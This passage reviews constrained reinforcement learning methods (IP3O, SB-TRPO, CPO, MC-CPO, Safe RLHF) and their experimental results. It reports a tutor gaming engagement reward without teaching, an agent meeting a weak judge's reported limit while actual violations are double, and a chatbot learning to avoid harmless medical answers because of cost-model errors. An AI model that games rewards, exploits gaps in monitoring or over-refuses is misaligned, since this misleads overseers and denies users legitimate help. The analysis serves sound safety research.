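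Hazra and colleagues compared IP3O with other constrained algorithms at a limit of 25 and report most results as curves. IP3O had the lowest violations overall in running tasks, with b at 0.5, and in a second set of navigation and gathering tasks, with b at 1. In the Safety Gymnasium navigation tasks, with b at 0.1, the agent often exceeded its limit but earned much more reward. Changing b on the half-cheetah and humanoid produced the same tradeoff, so b partly takes over the role of the penalty weight.

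### A limit of zero

For some rules, such as a ban on hitting people, the violation limit must be zero. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) point out in *SB-TRPO* that a learned multiplier works badly in this case. Costs are never negative, so J_C − 0 is never negative either, and λ can rise but never fall. If the robot has occasional unavoidable accidents, λ keeps rising until the penalty outweighs the task reward.

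Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an older algorithm, has no such multiplier. It allows only a small change in the policy at each update. If no permitted change would meet the limit, it ignores reward and reduces cost as fast as possible. With a limit of zero, CPO can ignore reward for much of the training.

SB-TRPO instead calculates the largest cost reduction that a small update could achieve, requires each update to achieve 75% of that, and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. In practice it blends two steps, one best for reward and one best for cost. Suppose the reward step would raise cost by 2 and the cost step would lower it by 4. The update must lower cost by 3, which is 75% of 4, so the cost step gets a weight of 5/6 and the reward step 1/6.

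Wagner and colleagues tested seven robot tasks with five training runs each. The table gives reward, cost and the share of episodes without any violation for three of them:

| Method | Reaching goals | Car circling | Pushing a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 / 18 / 68% | 7.5 / 0.3 / 99% | 0.43 / 8.0 / 79% |
| PPO with learned multiplier | 2.8 / 42 / 47% | 8.7 / 22 / 86% | −0.47 / 27 / 59% |
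| TRPO with learned multiplier | 0.1 / 17 / 79% | 13 / 18 / 81% | −0.65 / 9.3 / 78% |
| CPO | −1.5 / 9.3 / 86% | 1.0 / 1.0 / 99% | −1.6 / 5.8 / 77% |

SB-TRPO had the best balance in these tasks, but it still broke the rule in about a third of episodes when reaching goals. CPO broke it less often there, but its reward was negative. Wagner and colleagues attribute part of the remaining gap to rare cost signals and noisy estimates, which affect all the methods. They recommend adding other safeguards when the robot is in use.

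They also gave the older methods a looser limit of 15, which permits more violations whether or not they help with the task. On the easier tasks, the agents used the extra allowance and became much less safe without earning substantially more reward. On the harder tasks, reward rose modestly and safety clearly fell.

### A tutor that entertains instead of teaching

*MC-CPO* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) applies learned multipliers to an automatic tutor whose reward is the student's engagement. The tutor can offer a topic only when the student has mastered its prerequisites. Three multipliers penalise too little progress, too little mental effort and engagement without learning. For comparison, a fixed-penalty tutor loses 0.5 points for too little progress and 1 point for engagement without learning.

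In their simplest test, the tutor makes one choice. An empty activity earns 1 point and breaks the rule, and a lesson earns 0.6 and follows it:

| Tutor | Reward | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.999 | 99.8% |
| MC-CPO | 0.600 | 0.07% |

A tutor trained without correction and filtered afterwards earned almost no reward, because it had never learned to give the lesson. A fixed penalty would be enough here: the gap is 0.4 points, so either fixed weight already makes the lesson the better choice.

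A longer test has five topics and five steps. Each lesson earns 0.6 and succeeds 80% of the time, while the empty activity still earns 1. The uncorrected tutor chose the empty activity 93% of the time and had a return of 4.77. MC-CPO chose it 30% of the time and had a return of 3.54, and it reduced engagement without learning by 44%. The filtered tutor never chose it and had a return of 2.94.

MC-CPO's advantage over filtering is that it caused less engagement without learning (2.59 against 3.63). The filtered tutor often repeated topics the student already knew. Olukola and Rahimi count MC-CPO's higher return as an advantage, but five lessons earn at most 2.94 after discounting, and the tutor can exceed that only by choosing empty activities.

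They also used records from two tutoring platforms, where 26.5% and 3.1% of interactions showed engagement without a gain in mastery. They report that MC-CPO raised learning per episode by 18.3% and 54.0%, and that fixed penalties did no better than no correction in any setting. The small tests don't explain why fixed penalties failed. In the five-topic test, fixed penalties reduce the empty activity's value to 0, while a lesson on a new topic is still worth 0.3 on average. Unlike the fixed-penalty tutor, MC-CPO also restricts the available topics, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning the weights.

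### Limits on what a judge reports

A learned multiplier can correct a badly chosen weight but not bad labels. Suppose a judge in the maze catches half of all violations and raises no false alarms. With a limit of 0.25 reported violations, the multiplier λ settles at 8 instead of 4, and the agent takes the short route half the time. Reported violations then meet the limit, but actual violations are twice the limit. If the judge also flags one in ten steps that aren't violations, both routes again average 0.7 flags, so no policy meets the limit and λ grows without bound.

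For language models, the cost usually comes from a trained model. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of chatbot replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to label each reply as safe or unsafe. The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model. The harmlessness comparisons and safety labels train a cost model, which should give unsafe replies a score above 0 and safe ones a score below 0. A learned multiplier then keeps the chatbot's average cost under a limit, while a separate penalty discourages it from departing from the original model.

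With separate comparisons, annotators don't have to weigh helpfulness against harm. They can rank a refusal to answer first for harmlessness and last for helpfulness, and the multiplier later sets the relative weight of the two. However, a limit on the average cost lets very safe replies offset dangerous ones. If nine replies score −2 and one scores +10, the average is −0.8, which meets a limit of 0 even though one reply in ten is clearly unsafe. If the cost model gives harmless medical answers high scores, those errors also raise the multiplier, and the chatbot learns to avoid such answers.

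### When following the rule lowers the reward

When the best policy for the task breaks a rule, obeying the rule necessarily lowers the return. The correct multiplier measures this loss as the return the agent would gain for each additional violation allowed. In the maze it is 4, so raising the limit from 0.25 to 0.35 would add 0.4 to the return. In the one-choice tutoring task, obeying the rule loses a total of 0.4 points, the difference between the empty activity and the lesson, and no training method can avoid this loss.

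If the best policy is already within the limit, as it may have been on the two tasks where Tomilin and colleagues' plain PPO met it, λ should fall to 0 and the rule does not reduce the agent's reward. The rule can also reduce reward only slightly when violations happen by accident or while the agent is stuck, as in many of the text adventures.

In other cases the agent loses reward it could have earned without breaking the rule. Without a penalty, Tessler and colleagues' walking robot earned a reward of 3,364 at 24.6% torque, just inside the limit. With a learned penalty, it earned 592 at almost the same torque, so training missed a policy that earned more than five times as much within the limit. The robot may have exceeded the limit early in training, which would have raised λ and discouraged it from learning to walk well, but the final figures don't show whether this happened.

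Wagner and colleagues show how CPO can get stuck in this way. In their example, the agent earns reward for entering a second state, where one action risks a violation and another is safe. The best policy enters and takes the safe action. But while the agent still sometimes takes the risky action, staying out also reduces cost, and CPO uses its whole update to reduce cost as fast as possible. The probability of entering therefore never rises above its starting value. An agent that starts with a 50% chance of entering can earn at most half of the best return.
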